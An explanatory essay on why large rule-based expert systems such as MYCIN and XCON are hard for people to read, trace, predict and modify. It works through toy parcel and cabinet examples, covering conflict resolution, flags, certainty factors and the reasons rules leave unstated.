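# Why large hand-written rule bases become hard for people to understand

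## What a rule base is and why it was expected to be readable

A rule base is a computer program that consists of many separate if-then statements. Each statement, called a rule or a production, pairs conditions with actions. When the conditions match the facts the program currently holds, the program may carry out the actions. The logician Emil Post proposed the general scheme in 1943, and by the 1970s researchers in artificial intelligence were using it in two ways. Psychologists wrote small sets of rules as models of how people remember things and solve problems. Engineers built expert systems, programs meant to give the advice a specialist would give, and stored the specialist's knowledge as rules, sometimes hundreds or thousands.

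Engineers liked rules largely because outsiders could read them. A physician who had never programmed could look at one rule of a medical system and object that it was bad medicine. It is much less obvious that anyone can understand a few thousand such rules as a whole. This is still relevant because some proposals for safer AI, such as cognitive emulation, would require systems whose reasoning people can follow step by step.

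### Three rules, run by hand

*The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI* (Davis and King, 1977) divides a rule-based program into the rules, a store of current facts, and an interpreter. Most later writers call the store working memory and the interpreter a rule engine. The engine compares the rules' conditions with working memory, picks one rule that matches, and carries out its actions, which usually add or change a fact. It repeats this cycle with the updated memory until no rule matches.

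Suppose a mail-order shop picks a carrier for each parcel with these rules:

- Rule 1: If the parcel contains a lithium battery, record that the parcel is hazardous.
- Rule 2: If the parcel is hazardous and has no carrier yet, send it by road.
- Rule 3: If the parcel is urgent and has no carrier yet, send it by air.

Suppose working memory holds two facts about a parcel, that it contains a lithium battery and that it is urgent. The engine also needs a policy for choosing among rules that match in the same cycle, which is called conflict resolution. Many policies exist. This engine picks the earliest matching rule in the list and never applies a rule twice to the same facts. On the first cycle, Rules 1 and 3 match. Rule 1 comes first, so it acts and adds the fact that the parcel is hazardous. On the second cycle, Rules 2 and 3 match, and Rule 2 acts and sends the parcel by road. On the third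 cycle, Rule 3 no longer matches because the parcel now has a carrier, so the run stops.

That was forward chaining, which works from facts to conclusions. Backward chaining starts from a goal, here "find the carrier", and works through the rules whose actions would achieve it. The engine tries Rule 2, but working memory contains nothing about hazard, so determining the hazard becomes a new goal. Rule 1 can determine it but depends on whether there is a battery. No rule concludes anything about batteries, so the program asks the user. If the answer is yes, Rule 1 acts, then Rule 2, and the parcel goes by road as before. Davis and King note that running one set of rules in different directions produces "quite different systems".

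In either direction, no rule calls another. Rule 1 does not mention Rule 2 but adds a fact to working memory that Rule 2 needs. Davis and King consider this indirect communication perhaps the most fundamental characteristic of such systems, and the argument that rule bases are readable depends mainly on it.

### The modularity claim

In an ordinary program one procedure calls another by name, so a programmer who deletes a procedure usually breaks whatever called it. *Production Systems Are Modular*, a textbook page, describes rules, by contrast, as self-contained chunks of knowledge, any of which a person can alter or replace without rewriting the others or disabling the program. Davis and King define the property more carefully, calling a program highly modular if a person can add, delete or replace any functional unit "with no unanticipated change to other functional units". They argue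 that many systems will go on behaving reasonably as rules are removed one after another, since each remaining rule still acts only when its own conditions hold. They expect this to go better for expert systems, which often contain overlapping rules, than for psychological models, whose designers use as few rules as possible. Their argument is close to a thought experiment, and they report no count of how many rules anyone removed before the behaviour went wrong.

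Other builders made stronger claims, which Bottaci (1985) collected in a doctoral thesis, *The Modifiability of Rule-Based Expert Systems*. Frederick Hayes-Roth wrote in 1985 that each rule "approximates an independent nugget of know-how", so that people can refine and extend a system a little at a time. John McDermott, who built R1 (later known as XCON) to configure computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, called refining and extending such a rule base "quite easy". Edward Shortliffe argued that people need a diagram of the whole tree to extend a decision tree safely, whereas someone writing a rule can add an isolated fact and leave the program to work out when it is relevant. All of them were describing their own systems, several while the system was still new.

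Shortliffe's system, MYCIN, advised physicians on infections and came to hold about five hundred rules. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a chapter in the 1984 volume on the project that he edited with Bruce Buchanan, explains why the team settled on rules. They had first tried a semantic network, a web of concepts with labelled links, and found it hard to get even a page or two of a medical textbook into it. They also found it useless to ask their collaborating physicians for everything they knew. Discussing particular difficult patients worked much better. The physicians would justify a question or a decision, and the knowledge engineers (the people who turn an expert's knowledge into rules) could write the justification as a single rule, which the physicians then examined and criticised without difficulty. The physicians also did not need to worry about the order of the rules, because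 MYCIN chained backward and tried every rule that bore on a hypothesis, adding up the evidence, where another engine might have stopped at the first success.

In the same volume, *Knowledge Engineering* warns about the older practice of "handcrafting", in which a programmer writes an expert's knowledge straight into program code. The first version of DENDRAL, a chemistry program, stored the atomic weight of carbon inside a function, and somebody had to edit the function whenever a new element came up. When the programmer and the expert are different people, according to the chapter, it is nearly impossible to keep such a program's expertise consistent if it "grows large by small increments". This warning is about code, and separate rules were supposed to solve the problem. But the chapter also says that expert systems have to grow by increments, because nobody can define the knowledge as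 one complete block. The warning therefore applies to rule bases too, unless the rules are as independent as the modularity claim says.

### Asking MYCIN why and how

The most impressive support for readability came from MYCIN's explanation facility. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, illustrates it with a sample consultation. After fourteen questions, the program prompts the physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN prints that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, and lists what it has already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped, and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). It then displays the rule it is applying, Rule 037. Under this rule, if the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence that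 the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, with a certainty of .8 on a scale from −1 to 1.

If the physician types WHY a second time, the program moves up one level and explains that the category matters because Rule 003 uses it to find the organism's identity. HOW works in the other direction, showing where a fact came from. If the physician types HOW about the organism being facultative, the program cites Rule 027. For the gram stain, it replies that the physician supplied it in answer to question 11. With the shop's rules, a clerk who typed WHY at the battery question would get Rule 1, and a second WHY would bring up Rule 2.

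Two design features make this possible. The first is a history tree, which the program builds during a consultation. Each node is a goal, together with the questions and rules the program tried for it and the reason any rule failed. WHY moves up the tree and HOW moves down it. The program can also answer some questions about why it did not reach a conclusion by finding what blocked the relevant rules. The second feature is the rigid format of the rules. Each rule is built from a library of 60 primitive functions, and each function has a template, so the program can put any rule into English, including a newly added one, without a separate description of it.

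MYCIN's explanation facility could only display what the team had put into rules. MYCIN at first chose drugs using ordinary program code, so it could not justify that advice as it justified its diagnoses until William Clancey rewrote that part. The facility did not read the rule engine either. Programmers had written their knowledge of how the engine worked into each answering routine by hand. Clancey's later critique, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, concerns the reasons and strategies that the rules leave out.

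### Four tests of legibility

WHY and HOW let a physician see which rules acted in one consultation. People mean several other things by understanding a program, and a system can be good on one and poor on the rest. Legibility, as the word is used from here on, is how far people can do the following:

- Read one rule: a person who knows the subject can tell from the rule's text what it does and whether it is right.
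- Trace one run: a person can reconstruct which rules acted on a given case, in what order, and why each of them acted when it did.
- Predict a new case: a person can tell, before the system runs, what it will do with facts it has not met.
- Change the system safely: a person can add, delete or alter a rule, and get the intended effect and no other.

Davis and King discuss the explanation of single actions, the visibility of behaviour and modifiability under separate headings, and reach different conclusions about them. They argue that stating a rule should be enough to explain one step, provided the rule includes its own context. But they concede that the system's overall behaviour may not be at all evident from a review of the rules, "even for very simple tasks".

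The shop's rules pass the reading test easily because anyone can check each one against what they know of parcels and batteries. Tracing them takes more information than the rules themselves contain. On the first cycle Rules 1 and 3 both matched, and to know which acts first, the reader needs the engine's policy and the order of the list. With three rules this is a minor problem, and a printed log would supply the missing information.

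Prediction is harder, because there is no log yet. Someone who checks only the rule about urgent parcels will conclude that an urgent parcel with a battery goes by air, but it goes by road. The only reliable way to predict the outcome is to work through all the rules mentally, as the engine would. If Rule 3 is moved to the top of the list with its wording unchanged, it acts first and the parcel goes by air. Davis and King describe the same effect in real models. Some of the rule sets that Allen Newell wrote to simulate a memory experiment differ only in the order of two rules, yet behave very differently.

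As an example of a change, suppose the shop starts to sell power banks, which its stock list does not describe as containing batteries. A clerk adds Rule 4 at the end of the list: if the parcel contains a power bank, record that the parcel is hazardous. The rule is true and almost a copy of Rule 1. When the clerk tests it on an ordinary parcel with a power bank in it, Rule 4 acts, then Rule 2, and the parcel goes by road. But if the parcel is urgent, Rules 3 and 4 both match on the first cycle. Rule 3 acts first because it is earlier in the list, so the power bank goes by air. Rule 4 then records the hazard, but Rule 2 applies only to parcels without a carrier, so it does not act on this one.

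Under backward chaining, the same addition does no harm. While pursuing Rule 2, the engine tries the rules that conclude something about hazard, including the new one, before it reaches Rule 3. This is roughly what Davis and King mean when they write that in a goal-directed system an author can simply throw a new rule "in the pot". So at least some of the disagreement over whether rules are modular comes from differences between engines. The shop's rules can still go wrong, though, because the result depends on the engine trying Rule 2 before Rule 3. MYCIN had less of this problem because its rules mostly added evidence to one another's conclusions and seldom blocked one another.

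However, *Knowledge Engineering* records that MYCIN's builders had to qualify their assumption that an expert could always write a new rule without looking at the others. Some experts wanted to see similar rules before assigning a certainty to a new one, which makes sense because .6 means little unless one knows the certainties of the neighbouring rules. Experts also sometimes needed to know how the engine would use the rule. After each set of changes, the knowledge engineer reran old cases, often in an overnight batch, and took any new errors back to the expert. The expert then tried new cases until problems turned up. This testing would catch the problem with the urgent power bank only if somebody thought to try such a case.

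Bottaci tested the modularity claim more directly by building small systems. He wrote a route-finding program first as a set of rules, then as a better organised set, and then with the better organisation but no rules. He compared how easily each could be modified, for example to add a new road, and only the first was hard to modify. He concluded that rules are easy to extend only if they incorporate a suitable organisation of knowledge, and that other representations with the same organisation do just as well. His examples are tiny and he chose them himself, but they suggest that the ease of modification credited to the if-then form came from the organisation.

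## How rules interact and produce an order of events that none of them states

The engine in the parcel example takes the earliest matching rule in the list. Other engines ignore the order of the list. OPS5, which Charles Forgy developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is a rule language from the same family as the one used for XCON. It chooses among matching rules mainly by how new their facts are.

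On each cycle, OPS5 finds every way its rules match working memory. If a cabinet has two free slots, a rule for putting a disk into a free slot matches twice. Each match is called an instantiation and consists of a rule and the facts that satisfy its conditions. All the instantiations on one cycle make up the conflict set. Each fact has a time tag, a number that is higher for later facts. When a rule changes a fact, OPS5 deletes the old version and stores the new one under a new tag, so the changed fact counts as new.

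The programmer can choose between two policies, LEX and MEA. LEX narrows the conflict set in this order until one instantiation remains:

- Refraction: discard every instantiation that has already acted. Otherwise the engine could apply one rule to the same facts for ever.
- Recency: compare the newest fact in each instantiation and prefer the newer. If they tie, compare the second newest, and so on. If one instantiation runs out of facts first, the other wins.
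- Specificity: if recency leaves a tie, prefer the rule whose conditions contain more tests.
- If there is still a tie, choose arbitrarily.

MEA, named after means-ends analysis, adds one comparison right after refraction. This step compares the facts that match each rule's first condition and prefers the rule with the newest one. Programmers use the first condition to name the current goal, so rules for the latest goal are chosen over rules that still match an earlier one.

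The designers had good reasons for these policies. McDermott and Forgy argued that a system that has to grow and cope with unexpected demands needs different support from its interpreter than one crafted by hand for a constrained setting. Specificity lets an author write a general rule for disks and later add an exception for one model without editing the general rule, because the exception takes precedence when both rules match the same facts. Recency keeps the program on the subtask it has just started. UT Austin's teaching page *Conflict Resolution* describes the result as a "depth-first" bias, meaning that the program follows up its latest result before it returns to older ones.

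### A second cabinet

Part of XCON's work was fitting components into cabinets. A toy version needs only three rules, numbered afresh here:

- Rule 1: If a disk is unplaced and a slot is free, put the disk in that slot.
- Rule 2: If a power supply is unplaced and a slot is free, put the power supply in that slot.
- Rule 3: If something is unplaced and no slot is free, add a cabinet with two free slots.

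Suppose working memory holds four facts, from oldest to newest: slot A is free (tag 1), slot B is free (tag 2), a power supply is unplaced (tag 3), and a model-X disk is unplaced (tag 4). The engine uses LEX. On the first cycle, Rules 1 and 2 both match, each with either slot. The engine fires Rule 1 because the disk is the newest fact, and the disk goes in slot B because B is newer than A. On the second cycle, only Rule 2 matches, and it puts the power supply in slot A. Both parts now have slots, and one cabinet is enough.

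Then an engineer decides that a model-X disk should have a spare slot for expansion, and adds a rule:

- Rule 4: If a model-X disk is in place, has no reserved slot yet, and a slot is free, reserve that slot.

The same order now runs as follows.

| Cycle | Matching rules, with the tags of their facts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 1 (4 with 2 or 1); Rule 2 (3 with 2 or 1) | Rule 1 puts the disk in slot B. The disk's new record gets tag 5 and the slot's gets tag 6. |
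| 2 | Rule 4 (5 with 1); Rule 2 (3 with 1) | Rule 4 reserves slot A, whose record gets tag 7. |
| 3 | Rule 3 (3) | Rule 3 adds a cabinet with free slots C (tag 8) and D (tag 9). |
| 4 | Rule 2 (3 with 9 or 8) | Rule 2 puts the power supply in slot D. |
| 5 | None | The run stops. |

The customer pays for a second cabinet that holds one power supply. Rule 4 does not mention cabinets and Rule 3 does not mention reservations, and anyone who knows the hardware could read all four rules without objecting to any of them. The engineer who wrote Rule 4 presumably meant to reserve a slot if one was left over. But "a slot is free" is true as soon as the disk is placed, even though the power supply is not. Rule 4 runs at that point because placing the disk produced a new fact, and recency favours new facts.

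Rule interaction means that one rule changes whether or when another rule acts, or what effect it has. Here Rule 4 stops Rule 2 from acting when it otherwise would have, and causes Rule 3 to act. The sequence "place disk, reserve slot, buy cabinet, place power supply" is an example of emergent control flow, an order of events that results from the rules and the engine together but is not written down anywhere.

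The result depends on the order in which the components entered memory, which looks irrelevant. If the disk had entered before the power supply, the power supply would have gone into slot B first and the disk into slot A. No slot would then have been free for Rule 4, and the customer would have bought one cabinet. Two customers could therefore get different bills for the same components because a clerk typed them in a different order.

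An engine that takes rules in written order would also sell one cabinet. After Rule 1 places the disk, Rules 2 and 4 both match, and Rule 2 acts because it is higher in the list. The disk then has no spare slot, which is probably what the engineer wanted. As with the power banks, whether the new rule is safe depends on the engine, and some rule languages let the programmer vary how the engine chooses between matching rules within a program. In the language that LispWorks documents, rules are grouped into contexts, and each context has its own ordered list of tactics. These can include priority, recency, specificity and load order, as well as their opposites. Moving Rule 4 to another context could therefore change the bill, even if the rule's text stayed the same.

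A small edit to Rule 4, leaving out the condition that the disk has no reserved slot yet, does worse damage. The run is the same up to the third cycle. Then Rule 3 adds slots C and D, and Rule 4 matches again, because pairing the disk with a new slot creates a new instantiation, which refraction does not exclude. Rules 2 and 4 can both use slot D, but the disk's record is newer than the power supply's, so Rule 4 fires. It reserves D and then C. No slot is free and the power supply is still unplaced, so Rule 3 matches again.

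Refraction does not stop Rule 3 from acting on this power supply again. OPS5 treats an instantiation as new if it has left the conflict set and come back, so that rules that test for an absence can respond when the absence recurs. Rule 3's instantiation left when slots C and D appeared, so the rule acts again when the instantiation returns, and the program adds cabinets for ever.

### Why the order is hard to read

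*An Overview of Production Systems* (Davis and King, 1975) describes the two design features behind this behaviour. An ordinary program records its progress separately from the facts about the problem, but a rule engine keeps both in a single store, its working memory. The engine also chooses its next rule afresh on every cycle, using everything in that store, so in principle any rule could act next.

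Davis and King conclude that a reader of such a program has to keep the entire contents of memory in mind and scan the entire rule set at each step. They illustrate this with a program by Donald Waterman that adds two single-digit numbers by counting. The conventional version sets a counter to zero and a running total to the first number. It then adds one to each until the counter reaches the second number. This takes five short lines, and a reader can see from their order that the first line runs once, at the start.

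Waterman's rule version has five rules. One of them amounts to "if the first number is known and there is no running total yet, make the total equal to the first number". Without the condition about the missing total, which plays no part in the arithmetic, the engine could not tell that the starting step was over. The order of the rules matters too. If the fifth rule came first, the program would not add at all. The comparison is a little unfair to rules, as Davis and King acknowledge, because Waterman's program also learns. After adding 4 and 2, it has written seven new rules that record its results. A version that only added would be simpler.

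Programmers call such bookkeeping facts flags, tags, markers or control elements. Davis and King distinguish two uses. Some control elements describe a state of the problem that a person would recognise, such as "all disks are in place", and many rules, including ones written later, may respond to them. Others are arbitrary symbols, such as A00124, that one rule deposits so that one other rule will act on the next cycle. Davis and King call this sending a "private message through a public channel". The first rule has in effect called the second by name, which the rule format was supposed to make unnecessary. They think frequent use of such symbols suggests that the task does not suit rules or that the programmer has divided it up badly.

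Davis and King quote Thomas Moran, who built a model of mental imagery out of rules and found it so delicate that "one little slip with a tag and it goes off the track". He also found it slow to change, because every change meant readjusting the signals. His rules showed a related problem that Davis and King call implicit context. In an ordered list, a later rule can be right only when the conditions of the earlier ones have failed, even though its text does not mention them. In written order, Rule 4 behaves well only because Rule 2 is above it, which someone reading Rule 4 alone would not know.

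Flags are still hard to avoid, because many tasks have an order. Georgeff (1979), in *A Framework for Control in Production Systems*, explains why hiding that order in flags damages modularity. A rule that responds to a flag must take priority over every other matching rule, so the system acquires a privileged class of rules. The flag must also be unique to the rule that sets it and the rule that responds to it, and a programmer can confirm this only by checking the conditions of all the other rules. Flags also select rules by name instead of by content, so a new rule that belongs in the sequence does not join it automatically.

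Georgeff's alternative is to write the order down separately. A "controlled production system" consists of ordinary rules plus a control language that describes the sequences in which the rules may act. A rule enters the conflict set only if its conditions match and the control language allows it next. His example has seven rules for building strings of letters. One rule starts a string, three lengthen its run of a's, b's or c's by one letter, and three finish the runs. Without further control, the rules can produce strings with any number of each letter, such as aabccc. He then requires the three lengthening rules to act in turn, repeating that cycle any number of times before the finishing rules act. The same seven rules now produce only strings with equal numbers of each letter, such as aabbcc.

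Georgeff separates this kind of control, which determines what counts as a correct result, from conflict resolution, which he would leave to settle the remaining choices and improve efficiency. He argues that rule systems are modular and flexible because only certain kinds of information may control them, and that they can have explicit control without losing either quality. His argument is formal, and he acknowledges that a rule base without explicit control can do the same things if it keeps the control information in its memory. The benefit would be to the people who read and change the rules.

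The cabinet example suggests that a control language needs as much care as the rules. Suppose the engineer allows Rules 1 to 3 any number of times and then only Rule 4. Once the disk is in place, Rule 2 and Rule 4 are both permitted. If LEX makes the choice, it selects Rule 4. The control language then never allows a return to Rule 2, so the power supply is never installed. The engineer needs to allow Rule 4 only when everything has been placed, which depends on the facts as well as on the sequence of rules.

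OPS5 programmers usually handle this with goal elements, which are facts that name the current stage of the work. Rules 1 to 3 would begin with the condition that the goal is to place components, and Rule 4 with the condition that the goal is to reserve spare slots. Another rule would replace the first goal with the second once every component had a place. The cabinet order would then come out right under both LEX and MEA.

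*Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes Transformation, a working system organised in this way. It turned astronomers' descriptions of the observations they wanted into detailed parameters for scheduling the telescope. Its OPS5 rules were grouped under seven goals, some with subgoals, and each rule in the published examples begins by checking which goal is active. The rules for each goal or subgoal had their own file.

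The files made it easier to add a rule for merging exposures, because the maintainer could copy similar rules, and they made faults in merging easier to locate. They were less helpful for working out what else the new rule might change, since a fact it created could affect rules in a different file. This had become a pressing problem by then, because eight months after Transformation went into operation, the designer had handed it over to a colleague with little previous experience of the project.

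### Counting pairs and links

Any two rules might interact in a way that causes trouble, and n rules form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs. XCON grew to 6,200 rules, according to *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991). Those rules form about 19.2 million pairs, and adding one more rule would create another 6,200.

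This figure is the maximum number of pairs that can interact directly, and the real number is probably far lower. A rule about printer cables and a rule about memory boards may have no facts in common, and rules that serve different goals may never match on the same cycle. If each rule affects about ten others regardless of the system's size, the number of links grows only in proportion to the number of rules, and 6,200 rules would have about 62,000 links. But counting pairs can also understate the difficulty, because interactions run in chains. Three rules together produced the second cabinet. Rule 4 caused a problem for Rule 2 that a spare cabinet would fix, and Rule 3 added the cabinet and its cost.

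Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed a way to find which rules are linked. In their definition, one rule feeds another if a fact that the first may write matches a condition of the second. They compare the two patterns attribute by attribute. Two different constants rule out a match, but a variable matches anything, and so does an attribute that the condition leaves out. The test uses only the text of the rules, so it finds links that could arise on some set of data, even if such data never occur.

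Each link becomes an arrow in a network of rules. A network of n rules can have at most n² arrows, because a rule may feed any rule, including itself. The degree of coupling is the actual number of arrows divided by n². If it is 1, any rule could interfere with any other. The four cabinet rules have four arrows, leaving aside conditions that test for an absence. Rule 1 feeds Rule 4 by putting a disk in place, and Rule 3 feeds Rules 1, 2 and 4 by supplying free slots. The degree of coupling is therefore 4/16, or 0.25.

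The network is probably more useful than the ratio. When someone adds a rule that creates facts, the method lists the rules that use those facts as possibly affected. When a new rule removes facts, the method lists its siblings, the other rules that use facts from the same source, because the facts they need may be gone. Rule 4 removes free slots, and its siblings are Rules 1 and 2, so the method would have warned the engineer to look at Rule 2. Rule 3 acts when free slots run out, and none of the published examples includes a condition that tests for an absence, so it is unclear whether the method would have flagged Rule 3, which triggered the cabinet purchase.

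Lindenmayer and colleagues had not yet built the tool when they wrote the paper, so they report no degree of coupling for the Hubble system. The ratio would also be hard to compare between systems of different sizes. If every rule feeds ten others, the ratio is 0.1 for a hundred rules and about 0.0016 for 6,200, but a maintainer who changes one rule has ten others to check in both systems. The average number of links per rule, or the number for the most heavily linked rules, would be a better measure of the work involved.

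Yen and colleagues tried to make rules depend less on conflict resolution in their language, CLASP. When a CLASP rule fires, it invokes a named operation, such as displaying the status of a car. Each operation has several methods for different situations, and the operation's author states how the engine should choose among them. Yen and colleagues argue that this makes rules more predictable, because the reader sees an explicit choice instead of having to remember a general policy. They illustrate the benefit with a simple example and give no measurements from a large system.

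### When rules carry numbers

MYCIN's rules seldom blocked one another, but they interacted through their certainty factors. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), which dates from a 1986 workshop, shows that the problem was more fundamental than the experts' need to compare a new number with its neighbours.

Heckerman and Horvitz argue that people had treated two kinds of modularity as one. Syntactic modularity means that someone can add or delete a rule without having to edit the others, and the program will still run. Semantic modularity means that adding or deleting a rule leaves the others as true as they were. Rules have syntactic modularity by design. Heckerman and Horvitz hold that rules whose conclusions are certain are usually semantically modular too, except when a new rule contradicts an old one. For example, the rule that two parallel lines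 do not intersect holds whatever else a program contains.

This concession does not cover the cabinet rules, even though they contain no uncertainty. Deductive rules only add conclusions, so a theorem about parallel lines stays true once it has been proved. OPS5 rules also delete and change facts, so they can undo the conditions on which other rules depend. For example, "slot A is free" stops being true when another rule uses the slot.

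In MYCIN, each uncertain rule has a certainty factor, a number for how much a piece of evidence should raise or lower confidence in a hypothesis. Because each rule has only one number, this is right only if the evidence always has the same effect, regardless of what else is known. Heckerman and Horvitz use an example to show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Urn 1 contains equal numbers of white and black balls, urn 2 only white balls, and urn 3 only black balls. Somebody is given one of the urns at random, draws a ball, replaces it, and draws again. If the first ball is black, the probability of urn 1 stays at one third, but if a black ball follows a white one, the urn must be urn 1. No single number is therefore correct for the rule "if the ball is black, then it is urn 1".

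Under the conditions MYCIN's designers set for combining evidence, the certainty factor (CF) depends on a likelihood ratio, λ, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. One conversion that fits MYCIN's method is CF = (λ − 1)/λ when λ is at least 1, and CF = λ − 1 when it is less.

The first ball has a 1/2 probability of being black if the urn is urn 1. The probability is also 1/2 if the urn is not urn 1, because it is then equally likely to be urn 2, which never gives a black ball, or urn 3, which always does. If the first ball is black, λ is therefore 1 and the certainty factor is 0, meaning that the black ball is no evidence for or against urn 1. If the first ball is white and the second is black, the white ball has already excluded urn 3, and the only other alternative, urn 2, cannot produce a black ball. λ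 is then infinite, so the same rule needs a certainty factor of 1, which means certainty.

A fixed certainty factor works only in very simple situations. Suppose there are two urns, one with a third of its balls white and the other with two thirds, and each ball is put back before the next draw. A white ball then always has a certainty factor of −.5 for the first urn. When there are three or more mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case, fixed certainty factors are incompatible with updating on several pieces of evidence. MYCIN's central question, which organism is present, is of this kind because it has many possible answers.

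A similar problem arises when one piece of evidence bears on two hypotheses. Heckerman and Horvitz borrow a story about a Mr Holmes, whose neighbour telephones to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. An earthquake set it off last time, and on his way home he hears a radio report of another earthquake. The alarm is now much weaker evidence of a burglary. The number that gives the strength of the rule "if the alarm rings, then there is a burglary" therefore depends on the program's estimate of how likely an earthquake is, although the rule does not mention earthquakes.

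*Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Horvitz and Heckerman, 2014), a companion analysis from the same period, finds the same hidden assumption in INTERNIST-1, another medical expert system. The argument is mathematical and does not show how often the assumption made MYCIN's advice worse. Errors in the numbers may often have been too small to change a diagnosis. Buchanan and Shortliffe, who edited the book on MYCIN, nevertheless conceded in its closing remarks that many of the system's rules lacked what Heckerman and Horvitz call semantic modularity.

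This affects even the reading of a single rule. A physician can judge whether hospital-acquired infections differ from others in the way Rule 037 implies. But whether .8 is the right number depends on which other evidence the program has already taken into account, and the rule's text doesn't include that information.

Heckerman and Horvitz recommend influence diagrams, which show dependencies as arrows between propositions and attach probabilities to each one. These diagrams are still modular, though in a weaker sense. When Mr Holmes remembers that it is the first of April and that he played a prank on his neighbour a year ago, he adds "April fools" to the diagram with an arrow to "phone call". He has to reconsider the probabilities for the phone call but can leave the rest alone. However, a proposition with many arrows pointing to it needs a probability for every combination of causes.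 With ten possible causes for the alarm, each either present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations, although simplifying assumptions can often reduce how many probabilities an expert must estimate.

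## The reasons and strategies that rules leave out

A rule can be hard to understand even when it doesn't interact with other rules. In 1975, a few months after joining the MYCIN project, William Clancey wrote an essay about a rule that stopped the program from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words in the rule meant but could not see why it was correct.

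Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* explains that children should not be given tetracycline because it settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, which people do not want. MYCIN's rule base contained only the patient's age and the ban on the drug. The program could still apply the rule correctly, because the steps in between are the same for every child and don't need to be tested. Experts seem to drop such steps for the same reason. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken.

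The missing reason matters when a case is unusual. If a child has an infection that may be fatal and tetracycline is the best treatment, a physician who knows about the teeth can decide to break the rule, but someone who has only the rule can't tell whether the drug would stain the child's teeth or kill the child. Clancey's other example is a meningitis outbreak in the San Francisco Bay Area. The organism responsible, *Coccidioides*, normally infected people who had travelled to the San Joaquin Valley, but unusual winds had carried it to patients who had not been there. A person who knows how the infection spreads can allow for this, but a rule that links the disease to travel doesn't match these patients.

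### The rule on alcoholic patients

Rule 535 concerns meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. In simplified English, it has five conditions:

1. The patient has meningitis that needs treatment.
2. The only evidence about the organism is circumstantial.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is some evidence for two bacteria, *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (.3) and *E. coli* (.2). The order of the conditions does not change the rule's logical meaning. But MYCIN chains backward and takes up the conditions one at a time, so their order determines what it investigates first and what it asks the physician. With conditions 4 and 5 swapped, MYCIN could reach the same conclusions, but it would ask whether a six-year-old was an alcoholic. With 1 and 3 swapped, it would try to work out the type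 of meningitis before establishing that the patient had meningitis.

Condition 4 keeps the system from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Clancey calls it a screening clause, and it depends on the social assumption that children are not alcoholics. But it looks exactly like a medical restriction, so a reader could reasonably conclude that alcoholism does not expose younger patients to these bacteria. Bottaci points out that it does. A clinic that treated teenage drinkers would need to remove the condition, but the maintainer could not tell from the rule that this was safe.

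The first three conditions set the context, and about forty of MYCIN's rules begin with the same three. They make the program establish that there is an infection, then that it is meningitis, then that it is bacterial, before it considers particular bacteria. Physicians would recognise this as working down a classification of diseases from the general to the specific. However, MYCIN contains no such classification, and its knowledge base never explicitly records that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The rule writers intended this sequence, unlike the accidental one in the cabinet program, but they recorded it only in the arrangement of the conditions.

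That leaves condition 5 as the only one with specific medical content. Alcoholics have lower resistance to infection and sometimes breathe in secretions from the mouth and throat, which carry bacteria to the lungs. Clancey found that the vast majority of MYCIN's rules have only one such condition, apart from those for context and screening.

The order of MYCIN's questions is partly arbitrary. The program tries the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which is the order in which people entered them, so it tries the alcoholism rule (Rule 535) before the steroids rule (Rule 543). A physician watching a consultation sees intended and accidental ordering mixed together. In one excerpt, MYCIN asks about surgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, infection in hospital, two throat and ear conditions, removal of the spleen and burns, in that order.

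### Trying to teach from the rules

Clancey worked much of this out while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from the rules that experts had supplied for MYCIN. MYCIN already had WHY and HOW commands to explain its rules, but WHY only shows a user which goal a question serves. A student also needs to know why a rule is true and how to choose the next question with a different patient. GUIDON could not explain either, because the rules did not contain that knowledge. MYCIN's order of questions was also a doubtful standard for judging a student's, because much of it was arbitrary. Clancey's evidence for these points is his analysis of the rules and his experience building the program. He does not report how much students learned.

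He divides what was missing into strategic, structural and support knowledge:

- Strategic knowledge is a plan for the order in which to pursue goals and hypotheses, such as considering common causes before unusual ones.
- Structural knowledge is the set of categories that lets someone apply the plan to a subject, such as a classification of infections that marks which causes are common.
- Support knowledge is the justification for a rule, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth.

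Randall Davis had added meta-rules to MYCIN to control which of its other rules it tried first. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule made MYCIN try rules that mention the Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods, presumably because the Enterobacteriaceae are the more common cause of infections there. But the meta-rule includes neither that fact nor the principle of trying common causes first, so an author would have to write another meta-rule for each infection, and a student would never see the principle.

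Clancey argues that adding the causal steps to the rules would make a poor diagnostic program, because a physician often cannot observe those steps. Physicians usually work out how the bacteria entered the body after they have made the diagnosis. Causal detail also has no natural stopping point, and a full account of tetracycline soon reaches chemical bonding. He thinks an explanation satisfies people when it connects to something they already know, which may be more general than the rule. He tested this idea with a small program that related MYCIN's forty rules for bacterial meningitis to a standard sequence in which organisms enter the body, travel to a site, multiply and cause symptoms. For Rule 535, the program printed, in effect, the point about secretions and resistance.

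The gaps also made the system harder to change. The abstract of *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* states that people other than the original authors found the rule set difficult to modify. This is one of the most direct claims in the MYCIN literature about how hard the rules were to understand, but Clancey gives no data on who tried to modify them or how often they failed. He does report that reorganising the rules took many hours with the original authors, who had to explain what the conditions were for.

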